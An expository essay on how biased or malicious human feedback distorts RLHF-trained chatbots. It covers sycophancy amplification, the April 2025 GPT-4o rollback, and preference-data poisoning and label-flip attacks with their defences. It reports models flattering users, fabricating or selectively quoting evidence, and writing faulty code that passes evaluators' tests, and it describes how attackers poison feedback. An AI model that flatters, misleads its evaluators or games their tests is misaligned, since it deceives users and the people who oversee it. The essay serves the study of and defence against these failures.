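Suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess her business plan. A blunt answer with a true value of 1.0 correctly tells her that the plan will lose money. A flattering answer with a true value of 0.6 wrongly tells her that it will succeed. Annotators add 0.5 for flattery without noticing, so they treat the flattering answer as worth 1.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their chance of choosing the flattering answer would be σ(0.6 − 1.0), or 40 percent, without the bias. With the bias, it is σ(1.1 − 1.0), or 52 percent.

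With 100 labels on this pair, engineers would have a better than one in four chance of finding the blunt answer ahead by luck, but with 10,000 labels that chance would be less than one in a million. The larger sample measures annotators' choices more accurately, but it doesn't correct for bad choices.

Annotators may share a bias because most people have it or because they all follow the same instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction.

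### How training enlarges a small lead

Annotators in this example still choose the blunt answer almost half the time, but a model trained on their labels need not keep that balance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF, in which the trained model's chance of writing an answer is proportional to

(its chance under the starting model) × e^(k × score)

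Here k is the strength of optimisation, which rises as engineers weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the odds of the flattering one after training are e^(0.1k) to 1.

| Strength of optimisation (k) | Share of flattering answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.71 |
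| 30 | 95% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.60 |

At a strength of 1, the model flatters exactly as often as annotators choose flattery, so it fully inherits their bias. At higher strengths, it amplifies that bias. If the annotators had been unbiased, the blunt answer would have led by 0.4, and the same training would have nearly eliminated the flattering one.

Best-of-N sampling does something similar without further training. The system writes N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. If one answer in ten is flattering, and flattering answers score 1.1 while the rest score 1.0, a system that writes 16 answers will show a flattering one 81 percent of the time.

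Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for the change:

increase in the share of flattering answers = p(1 − p) × (F − B) / Z

Here p is the starting share, F and B are the averages of e^(k × score) over the flattering and the blunt answers, and Z is the average over all answers. For k = 10 the formula gives 23 percentage points, as in the table. If the starting model hardly ever flatters, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training has little flattery to amplify.

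When answers of each kind vary in score, the few highest-scoring answers largely determine F and B under strong optimisation. Suppose annotators compare one correction with ten answers that agree with the user. Nine of the ten each beat the correction 55 percent of the time. The tenth tells the user to stop taking her heart medicine, and it wins 5 percent of the time. In log-odds, each of the nine scores 0.20 above the correction and the tenth scores 2.94 below it, so agreement scores 0.11 below the correction on average. Very light training would therefore make agreement rarer, but stronger training would make it more common by dropping the dangerous answer and favouring the other nine.

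Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So optimisation amplifies whichever kind of response already scores higher, rather than favouring flattery in general, and on most of these prompts the correcting responses scored higher.

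### Whether people prefer flattery

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the bias in three sets of human preference labels. They used a language model to grade how far each response endorsed what the user had said, and whether the user's claim deserved it. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

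The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

That seems right about annotators, but a small difference is not very reassuring about the models. In the business-plan example, the flattering answer leads by only 5 points, 52.5 percent to 47.5, yet hard optimisation makes the model give it nearly every time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that labels that reward agreement because the users were right can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

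Reward models can also learn to favour features that people only slightly prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in how much jargon they used. The reward models chose a different response from the majority of human judges on more than half of these pairs.

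Users rating replies to their own messages may be more easily flattered than paid annotators. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

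Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on labels from users rating replies to their own questions than on labels from independent raters, though they did not test this. They reason that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and a user acting as the rater always shares it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

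OpenAI had been collecting labels of this kind through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment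 that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before release partly shared the problem. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. If users prefer flattery, a flattering model will pass a trial based on their preferences for the same reason that training produced it.

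By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some models early. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

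OpenAI still described the thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It attributed the problem to how much influence the ratings had relative to other reward signals.

### Answers that only look right

Evaluators who don't favor flattery can still share a blind spot, as the robotic hand's raters did. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something similar happens with text. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. 35 paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

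| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. On the stories, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, the model wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

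These results became a standard illustration of the danger, but the experiment had serious flaws. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story at all. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments more persuasive. When the three researchers used a newer model, supplied the full stories and made some smaller repairs, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent.

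Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators work under similar limits, although their paper had not mentioned this. Fluri and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. But their repair undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF had produced the effect. The original experiment is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

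### When every label is correct

A model can acquire a bias even when annotators make no mistakes. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) starts from the fact that the outputs people compare usually come from the model being trained. If the model's better answers happen to share some irrelevant feature, people who choose those answers will also choose the feature, and their labels don't record the reason for the choice.

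To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.21 percent of the pairs only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12 percent only the worst did. A survey of human judges gave similar figures, 36.05 and 1.31 percent.

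When shown pairs of answers with otherwise similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one that didn't mention AI 79.4 percent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 76.9 percent of such pairs. RLHF raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19.4 percent to nearly 100 percent, and best-of-N sampling with 16 answers raised it to 60 percent. The same method amplified all nine other biases tested, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and concern for the model's own survival.

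The effect depended on how strongly the keyword was linked to answer quality. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, best-of-N sampling did not make it more common. When the link was strong, replacing the reward model with an independent one that penalized the keyword did not help, because answers containing it were better. Training on the skewed preferences also spread the bias, though less strongly, to two models without the built-in link, raising the keyword's frequency from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other.

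Hahm and colleagues built the link themselves, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Their result still matters for the objection, which blames the respondents. Here the respondents did what they were asked, and the error came from treating a preference for an answer as a preference for everything about it.

### What choices cannot reveal

Engineers could easily remove the annotators' bias in the business-plan example if they knew it was 0.5, but the labels show only that annotators act as if the flattering answer were worth 0.1 more than the blunt one. The flattering answer's true value could be 0.6, with a bias of 0.5, or it could be 1.1, with no bias, because people like encouragement. Both accounts predict that annotators will choose the flattering answer 52 percent of the time, so engineers cannot find out which is right by collecting more labels.

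*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her mistakes. Even someone who knew exactly what she would do in every situation could not recover the two parts. Her behaviour would fit equally well with a perfectly rational person who wants whatever she does, a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it, or a person who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

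When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and showed that preferring the simplest theory does not help here. The three absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. For any sensible account, there is also another of nearly the same length with all the wants reversed.

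The proof shows that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour without assumptions about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about this, so people must share assumptions that do not come from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a minimal set of these assumptions would be enough to infer the rest.

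Assuming that flattery adds nothing to an answer's value is enough to correct the bias in the example. Suppose engineers make this assumption and show annotators pairs of answers that differ only in flattery. If people choose the flattering version 62 percent of the time, the bias is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. Subtracting it puts the blunt answer ahead by 0.4. But the assumption came from the engineers rather than the labels, and a user who wanted encouragement could reasonably object to it.

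In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could instead learn people's biases from demonstrations of their behaviour. Learning how the demonstrator planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from the approximations it required outweighed the gains. They recommended combining data with what is already known about human biases.

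A system can also intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and sees each one succeed or fail. Suppose she mistakes 40 percent of failures for successes. An option that works half the time will seem to her to work 70 percent of the time, and she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 70 percent of the time. Suppose instead that she has confirmation bias, and dismisses failures more readily the surer she is of an option. If the system makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, but she will keep choosing it. The paper proves that the system can distinguish the two users with a limited number of such failures, provided that the biased user starts out confident enough. The test can fail when the distortion is fixed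 and does not depend on what she believes.

Facts provide another kind of evidence. If the business fails, the flattering answer was wrong, whatever the annotators preferred.

### Remedies and how well they work

Expert annotators should help where there is a right answer that other people tend to miss. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o that ordinary users had not objected to. But experts do not always agree on what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports experts' ratings of chatbot responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well a response kept appropriate boundaries was 0.087, which means only about 9 percent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most over suicide and self-harm. The average of such ratings may match no expert's view.

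An AI judge can instead look for labels that people probably got wrong. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on well-known reasoning errors in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. For example, most people who are told about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated annotators who made such errors and had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias. Choices it rated as more likely to be biased counted less in training. The model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training, and the table shows how often it did so afterwards.

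| Biased labels for each correct one | Ordinary training | Suspect labels count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row shows that ordinary training amplified the errors in the labels. The labels were wrong 75 percent of the time, and the resulting model was wrong 98 percent of the time. The remedy worked even though most labels were wrong, because the judge supplied information that the labels did not contain. Methods that infer reliability from agreement would fail under these conditions. The remedy failed where the judge had no such information to add. The model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point on the four that it detected less than 55 percent of the time.

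AI judges have biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three then-leading models preferred a sycophantic response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also warns against simply replacing annotators with AI judges. In its experiments, people failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded choices, but the AI judges relied on superficial cues to detect swaps.

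Developers can give an AI judge written principles so that it does not have to imitate anyone's taste, but the wording of those principles can affect the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model against grading instructions that emphasised these values and against instructions that played them down. The instructions that emphasised them produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect was modest, even though the values were chosen to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random moved the result in both directions.

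If engineers know what the bias is, they can penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the business-plan example it is 0.1, which makes the two scores equal and leaves the model flattering half the time, as it did at the start. Removing the whole bias would take a penalty of 0.5. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Any such penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and strong optimisation may produce agreeable phrasings that the detector misses.

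To penalise known biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordy, vague or flattering version was marked as the loser, then retrained the reward models. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their performance on a general test changed little.

Methods meant to cope with unknown biases did less well against alignment tampering. With two specialised reward models, the keyword appeared in at most 59 and 67 percent of answers, but the trained models beat the starting model only 64 and 70 percent of the time. With a third, the keyword appeared in every answer and the win rate exceeded 90 percent. Hahm and colleagues also tried collecting new preferences from the trained model and repeating the process. By the fifth round, the keyword was spreading much more slowly because both answers in most new pairs contained it, so the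 labels no longer rewarded it. Answer quality also improved more slowly.

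## Deliberately false responses

A respondent who wants a particular wrong result can put false responses where they will produce it, so a few such responses can do more damage than many random mistakes by careless annotators.

Suppose engineers train a chatbot on 10,000 preference labels, 40 of which compare answers about whether a certain paint is safe for a child's bedroom. The paint is not safe. If annotators get 1 percent of all labels wrong at random, about 100 labels will be wrong, but probably none of the 40. If instead an employee of the paint's manufacturer supplies 30 of the 40, all deliberately false, and every other label is correct, only 0.3 percent of all labels are wrong, but three quarters of those about the paint favour the wrong answer. The chatbot's score on a test of general questions would hardly change.

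Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measured how much it matters which labels are wrong. They trained a simple model, far smaller than a chatbot, on 160,000 preference labels drawn from Reddit. They then flipped 30 percent of the labels, retrained the model, and measured how far its choices among 100 candidate replies shifted, on a scale where 0 means no change. Random flips caused a shift of 0.041, while the same number of flips on the most influential pairs caused a shift of 0.155, nearly four times as large. The researchers call 30 percent a severe stress test and do not suggest that real attacks are so extensive.

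### Means and medians

The damage also depends on how a system combines responses. Suppose five people rate an answer on a scale with no upper limit and give it 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7.4 and the median, the middle rating, is 7. If the last person writes 1,000 instead of 9, the mean jumps to 205.6, and larger numbers would raise it without limit. The median stays at 7, even if the person who gave 8 also writes 1,000. A third rating of 1,000 would make the median 1,000, because most of the ratings would then be false.

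When fewer than half of the ratings are false, they can still shift the median within the range of the honest ones. If 20 percent of a large set of ratings are false and all of them are very high, the median rises to a value above 62.5 percent of the honest ratings. If 40 percent are false, it rises above about 83 percent of the honest ratings.

A fixed scale limits how far one person can move the mean. With 1,000 ratings from 1 to 10, that limit is 0.009. Preference labels don't guarantee a similar limit, even though an annotator can only choose one output or the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, picking A over B 99.9 percent of the time implies a score gap of 6.9, and always picking A implies a gap with no upper limit. If a system fits separate scores to each annotator's labels and then averages them, a perfectly consistent annotator can have the same effect as someone who answers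 1,000 when there is no fixed scale.

### The limit on malicious errors

Many learning algorithms can overcome random errors at any rate below one half, but malicious errors are much harder, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a learner for which each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, has unlimited computing power, and can supply any example.

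For almost any task, a learner can guarantee an output error rate below a only if the malicious share of its examples is below

a / (1 + a)

The limit for an error rate of 10 percent is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this limit holds however many examples the learner receives.

Suppose a program is learning to recognise ducks, and a tenth of the photographs show grebes, which are not ducks. Among 1,000 honest examples, 100 are grebes labelled "not a duck". An adversary adds 100 more grebes labelled "duck", so the program now has 200 grebes, half with each label. It would have exactly the same examples if grebes were ducks and the adversary had added the ones labelled "not a duck". The program can't tell these two situations apart from the data, so whichever label it gives grebes will be wrong in one of them. In that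 situation it will misjudge every grebe, or 10 percent of photographs.

The adversary supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1 percent. If the program collected ten times as many examples and the adversary supplied the same share, the grebe labels would still be evenly split. If 9.1 percent of all labels had instead been wrong at random, about 91 percent of the grebe labels would have been correct, and the program could have learned the right answer easily.

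Rearranging the formula shows that a learner cannot rule out an error rate of m / (1 − m) when a share m of its examples is malicious.

| Malicious share of examples | Output error rate the learner cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |

These rates all exceed the malicious share, slightly or considerably, so in the worst case the system amplifies the errors. But Blanc and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited computing power can keep its error rate within a fixed multiple of the malicious share by searching for the rule that agrees with the most labels. Kearns and Li also hoped that learning could compensate for errors of any kind if something else kept them rare. However, a low average error rate does not guarantee the parent choosing paint a correct answer, because all the errors may concern that one question.

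In Kearns and Li's basic model, the adversary controls a random subset of the examples. Blanc and colleagues compared this adversary with a "nasty" one, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. An ordinary respondent is more like the first adversary, and an employee with access to the finished dataset is more like the second.

They found that any efficient algorithm that works for every possible mix of examples and tolerates the first adversary can be turned into one that tolerates the second at the same rate of corruption. If the mix is fixed in advance, the second adversary can be much harder to withstand. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are some artificial tasks that an efficient algorithm can learn well despite the first adversary, but on which no efficient algorithm can reach 51 percent accuracy when the second corrupts a hundredth as many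 examples. The difference shrinks to about a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same example twice with opposite labels.

### Annotators who exaggerate

Some people misreport their preferences without wanting to do harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want different things from a model and may misreport their preferences to get the behavior they want.

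Their simplest example has two annotators, here called Ravi and Mei. Ravi cares only about an answer's detail, and Mei only about its warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. The system adds up the values the annotators report for each answer and picks the answer with the higher total.

| | Total for A | Total for B | System picks | Real value to Ravi | Real value to Mei |
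|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ravi pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

Ravi gains 0.25 by lying and Mei loses 0.5. The damage can be far greater with other preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under an existing method of combining diverse preferences, a single strategic annotator can reduce the average benefit almost to zero when honest reports would have made it high.

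One response is to use a strategyproof method, under which no annotator can gain by misreporting. These methods can serve the group very badly, however. In the worst case, any of them gives k annotators at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two answers. Suppose there are ten annotators and the method always follows Ravi. If his favourite answer is worth 1 to him and nothing to the others, while another answer is worth almost 1 to all ten, the method delivers about a tenth of the available benefit. A method restricted to two answers performs badly when both are nearly worthless and a third is good.

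This is a worst case over all possible preferences, so Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for a method that does better under extra assumptions. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from each annotator's labels how much that person values each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth.
2. Because the labels are limited, calculate a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each feature separately, take the median across annotators.
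4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

Using the median removes most of the reason to exaggerate. Someone who already values warmth more than the median annotator can't raise the median by claiming to value it even more, and claiming to value it less could only lower it.

The method is approximately strategyproof, and the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator. The result approaches the best possible for the group as n and the number of annotators, k, both grow, but n has to grow much faster. One term in the error bound is proportional to k/√n, so going from 10 annotators to 100 takes 100 times as many labels from each to keep that term the same.

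The proof assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the labels reveal enough about every behaviour the system might adopt. It also assumes that the system can set the average level of each feature independently. Ravi's lie worked only because the more detailed answer was less warm. If the system could have maximised both, he would have had no reason to lie about warmth. The assumption therefore rules out the kind of conflict that gave him a reason to lie, but chatbots often face such conflicts, for instance between brevity and thoroughness. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three annotators mildly like a feature and two find it intolerable, the median is still in its favour.

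### False comparisons and flipped labels

Someone who wants to corrupt a set of preference labels could add false labels or flip existing ones. Flipping has more effect per label, because it removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. If 100 labels favour the right answer to a question, an attacker would have to add 101 false labels to outnumber them, but would have to flip only 51.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to make a model behave in a chosen way. Yang, Xu and Lai summarise the paper as showing that the number may be large. This is encouraging, but the proof is weaker than they suggest.

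For DPO, Nika and colleagues proved that the number of false comparisons an attacker needs is at least some threshold minus the number of honest comparisons. The threshold rises as the attacker's target gets further from the starting model. If the threshold is 36,000 and there are 10,000 honest comparisons, the attacker needs at least 26,000 false ones. With 50,000 honest comparisons, the minimum is negative, so the result doesn't show that the attacker needs any false ones. Honest data lowers the minimum because the proof has to cover cases in which the honest data already favour the attacker's target.

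Nika and colleagues reply that attackers usually want behaviour very different from the starting model's, which makes the first number large. They also calculated how many false comparisons would certainly be *enough*, a number that does grow with the amount of honest data. A large honest dataset may well offer protection, then, but they have not proved that it does. Their mathematics covers only simplified models, and they left label flipping to later work.

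Yang, Xu and Lai took up that question in an earlier paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). They point out that an attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom, because the comparisons are already fixed. But they later summarised their findings as showing that flipping a small, well-chosen subset of labels can still steer training towards a target. This doesn't contradict Nika and colleagues' result, because the two attackers can do different things.

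In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence that selects which pairs to remove without using their labels. Methods such as R3M look for labels that conflict with the rest, which can include honest labels on hard comparisons. The new defence instead calculates how much flipping each label would change training. In the simple models that Yang, Xu and Lai studied, this depends only on how different the two outputs are, so tampering with the label does not affect it. The defence then discards the most influential pairs, up to the number the attacker might have flipped, which here is 48,000 of the 160,000.

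| Labels flipped | Shift with ordinary DPO | Shift after discarding influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.018 |
| 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| The 48,000 most influential | 0.155 | 0.018 |

In the last row, the defence discarded exactly the pairs that had been flipped, so the only remaining effect is from losing 30 percent of the data. A gentler version, which gives influential pairs less weight instead of discarding them, worsened results by only 0.007 on clean data but allowed a shift of 0.064 under the same attack.

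An attacker who knows about the defence would presumably choose other pairs. When the researchers chose flips to steer the model towards a specific target, discarding pairs did not help on its own, but adding it to a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the shift slightly, from 0.130 to 0.118. In further tests, versions with this penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20 to 30 percent of labels were flipped, but with fewer flips they could do more harm than the attack.

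*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), published a month earlier, describes a defence for systems that keep learning while people judge them. The system tries a task repeatedly, and after each attempt a person says whether it was better than a standard attempt. An adversary can reverse a limited number of these answers. A false answer does the most damage where the system knows least, so the method limits the weight of comparisons there and fixes each weight before the answer arrives.

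The researchers proved that the resulting penalty grows in proportion to the number of reversed answers. In simulations with 6,000 attempts and 20 reversed answers, the system lost 2,603 to 2,700 units of reward compared with ideal behaviour, while a version without the weights lost 5,367 to 5,505. The system was designed to do well in the worst fifth of outcomes. In the researchers' bound, each reversed answer therefore adds five times as much to the penalty as it would if the system were designed for a good average.

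A version that assumed every answer was honest could lose less reward than the protected one, at least over a run of this length, because it was less cautious. But its uncertainty estimates became unreliable. With 80 reversed answers, its range of plausible values excluded the true value at some point in every trial. An engineer would have seen good results and had no warning that the system's confidence was misplaced.

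Both defences need an upper limit on the number of false responses. Engineers have to base this limit on what they know about who can respond and how often, because they can't work it out from the responses alone. For example, the program that learned about grebes could not determine whether the adversary had called them ducks or had denied that they were.

### Who can respond, and how often

In March 2016, Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it and influence what it said. Users soon had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day, blaming a coordinated attack by a small group of people.

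Public rankings of AI models face a similar problem. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and companies have an interest in the results. Suppose two models have won 1,000 votes each against one another. Adding 100 dishonest votes for one of them would give it a lead of about 17 points on the Elo scale, a common way to express such rankings, which could be enough to change the order of closely matched models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to estimate that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defences. They worked with the site's developers on measures that make manipulation more expensive, including login requirements and limits on how fast people can vote.

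Ratings of a chatbot's replies can also change what it states as fact. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that when developers train a language model on user ratings, a single user's upvotes and downvotes can teach it false information that it then repeats to other people. This was an experiment, not an incident in a public product, and a company that filters or pools its ratings could be much harder to influence. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that other users' ratings will always outweigh one person's.

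A system's protection depends largely on how hard it is to supply another false response. Against 10,000 honest ratings, an attacker needs 1,000 false ones to reach the 9.1 percent limit. If anyone can rate as often as they like, one person can do this alone. If each account can rate only once, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, which may be easy to get if accounts are free. If each account also requires proof of identity, the attacker needs 1,000 people. An identity check without a limit on ratings achieves much less, because one verified person could still submit all 1,000.

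These measures work less well on rare subjects. If only 50 honest people have rated answers about the paint, five dishonest people are enough to reach 9.1 percent of the raters, and 51 would be a majority, even if the chatbot has a million ratings in total. A limit on each person's share of *all* ratings would not prevent this. Developers would also have to limit how far a few people can change the chatbot's answers on one subject, which would slow down honest corrections from the few people who know about it.

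Knowing who the respondents are does not make them honest either. Ravi could be a paid annotator under his own name who labels no more pairs than anyone else. Test questions with known answers would not catch the manufacturer's employee, who has no reason to lie about anything except the paint, and a system that learns how far to trust each respondent would probably rate that person highly. Identity checks may also discourage honest respondents, since people may be unwilling to rate an answer about their health or debts under their real names. For a general chatbot, it may be better to let anyone rate replies but give the ratings little direct influence, and to check other evidence before making any change based on them.

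## False statements made to a system in conversation

A false statement in a conversation can make the chatbot's next reply wrong, whereas a false rating changes a chatbot only if its developers train on it. There are no other respondents whose answers could outweigh the user's, and the chatbot can often check the statement only against its own knowledge.

### What a good reply would be

| What the user does | Example | What the chatbot should do |
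|---|---|---|
| Asks a question with a false premise | "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | Correct the premise (he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect), then explain why |
| Mentions something that doesn't exist | A nurse lists the result of a blood test that nobody has ever developed | Admit that it doesn't recognise the test, ask about it, and interpret the other results |
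| "Corrects" a right answer | "No, the capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra" | Check again, keep the answer and give a reason |
| Leaves out a fact | A parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child | Ask for the child's age and weight |

If the chatbot can't check a premise, it can answer conditionally. For example, if a tenant says that her contract lets the landlord keep the deposit, the chatbot can begin its advice with "if the contract has that clause". Conditional answers also work when a missing fact has only two or three possible values. Otherwise it is better to ask, especially if a wrong guess could hurt someone. In an emergency, the chatbot should tell the user to call an ambulance before it asks any questions.

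A chatbot should distinguish what a user believes from what is true. If a man believes that antibiotics cure colds and wants help explaining this belief to his doctor, the chatbot can describe it accurately and still tell him it is false.

Some messages have no clear meaning. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes between pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", and odd sentences that would make sense in a suitable context. Asking what the user meant is a good response to either, though a user who wrote pure nonsense will probably have to start again.

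### False premises

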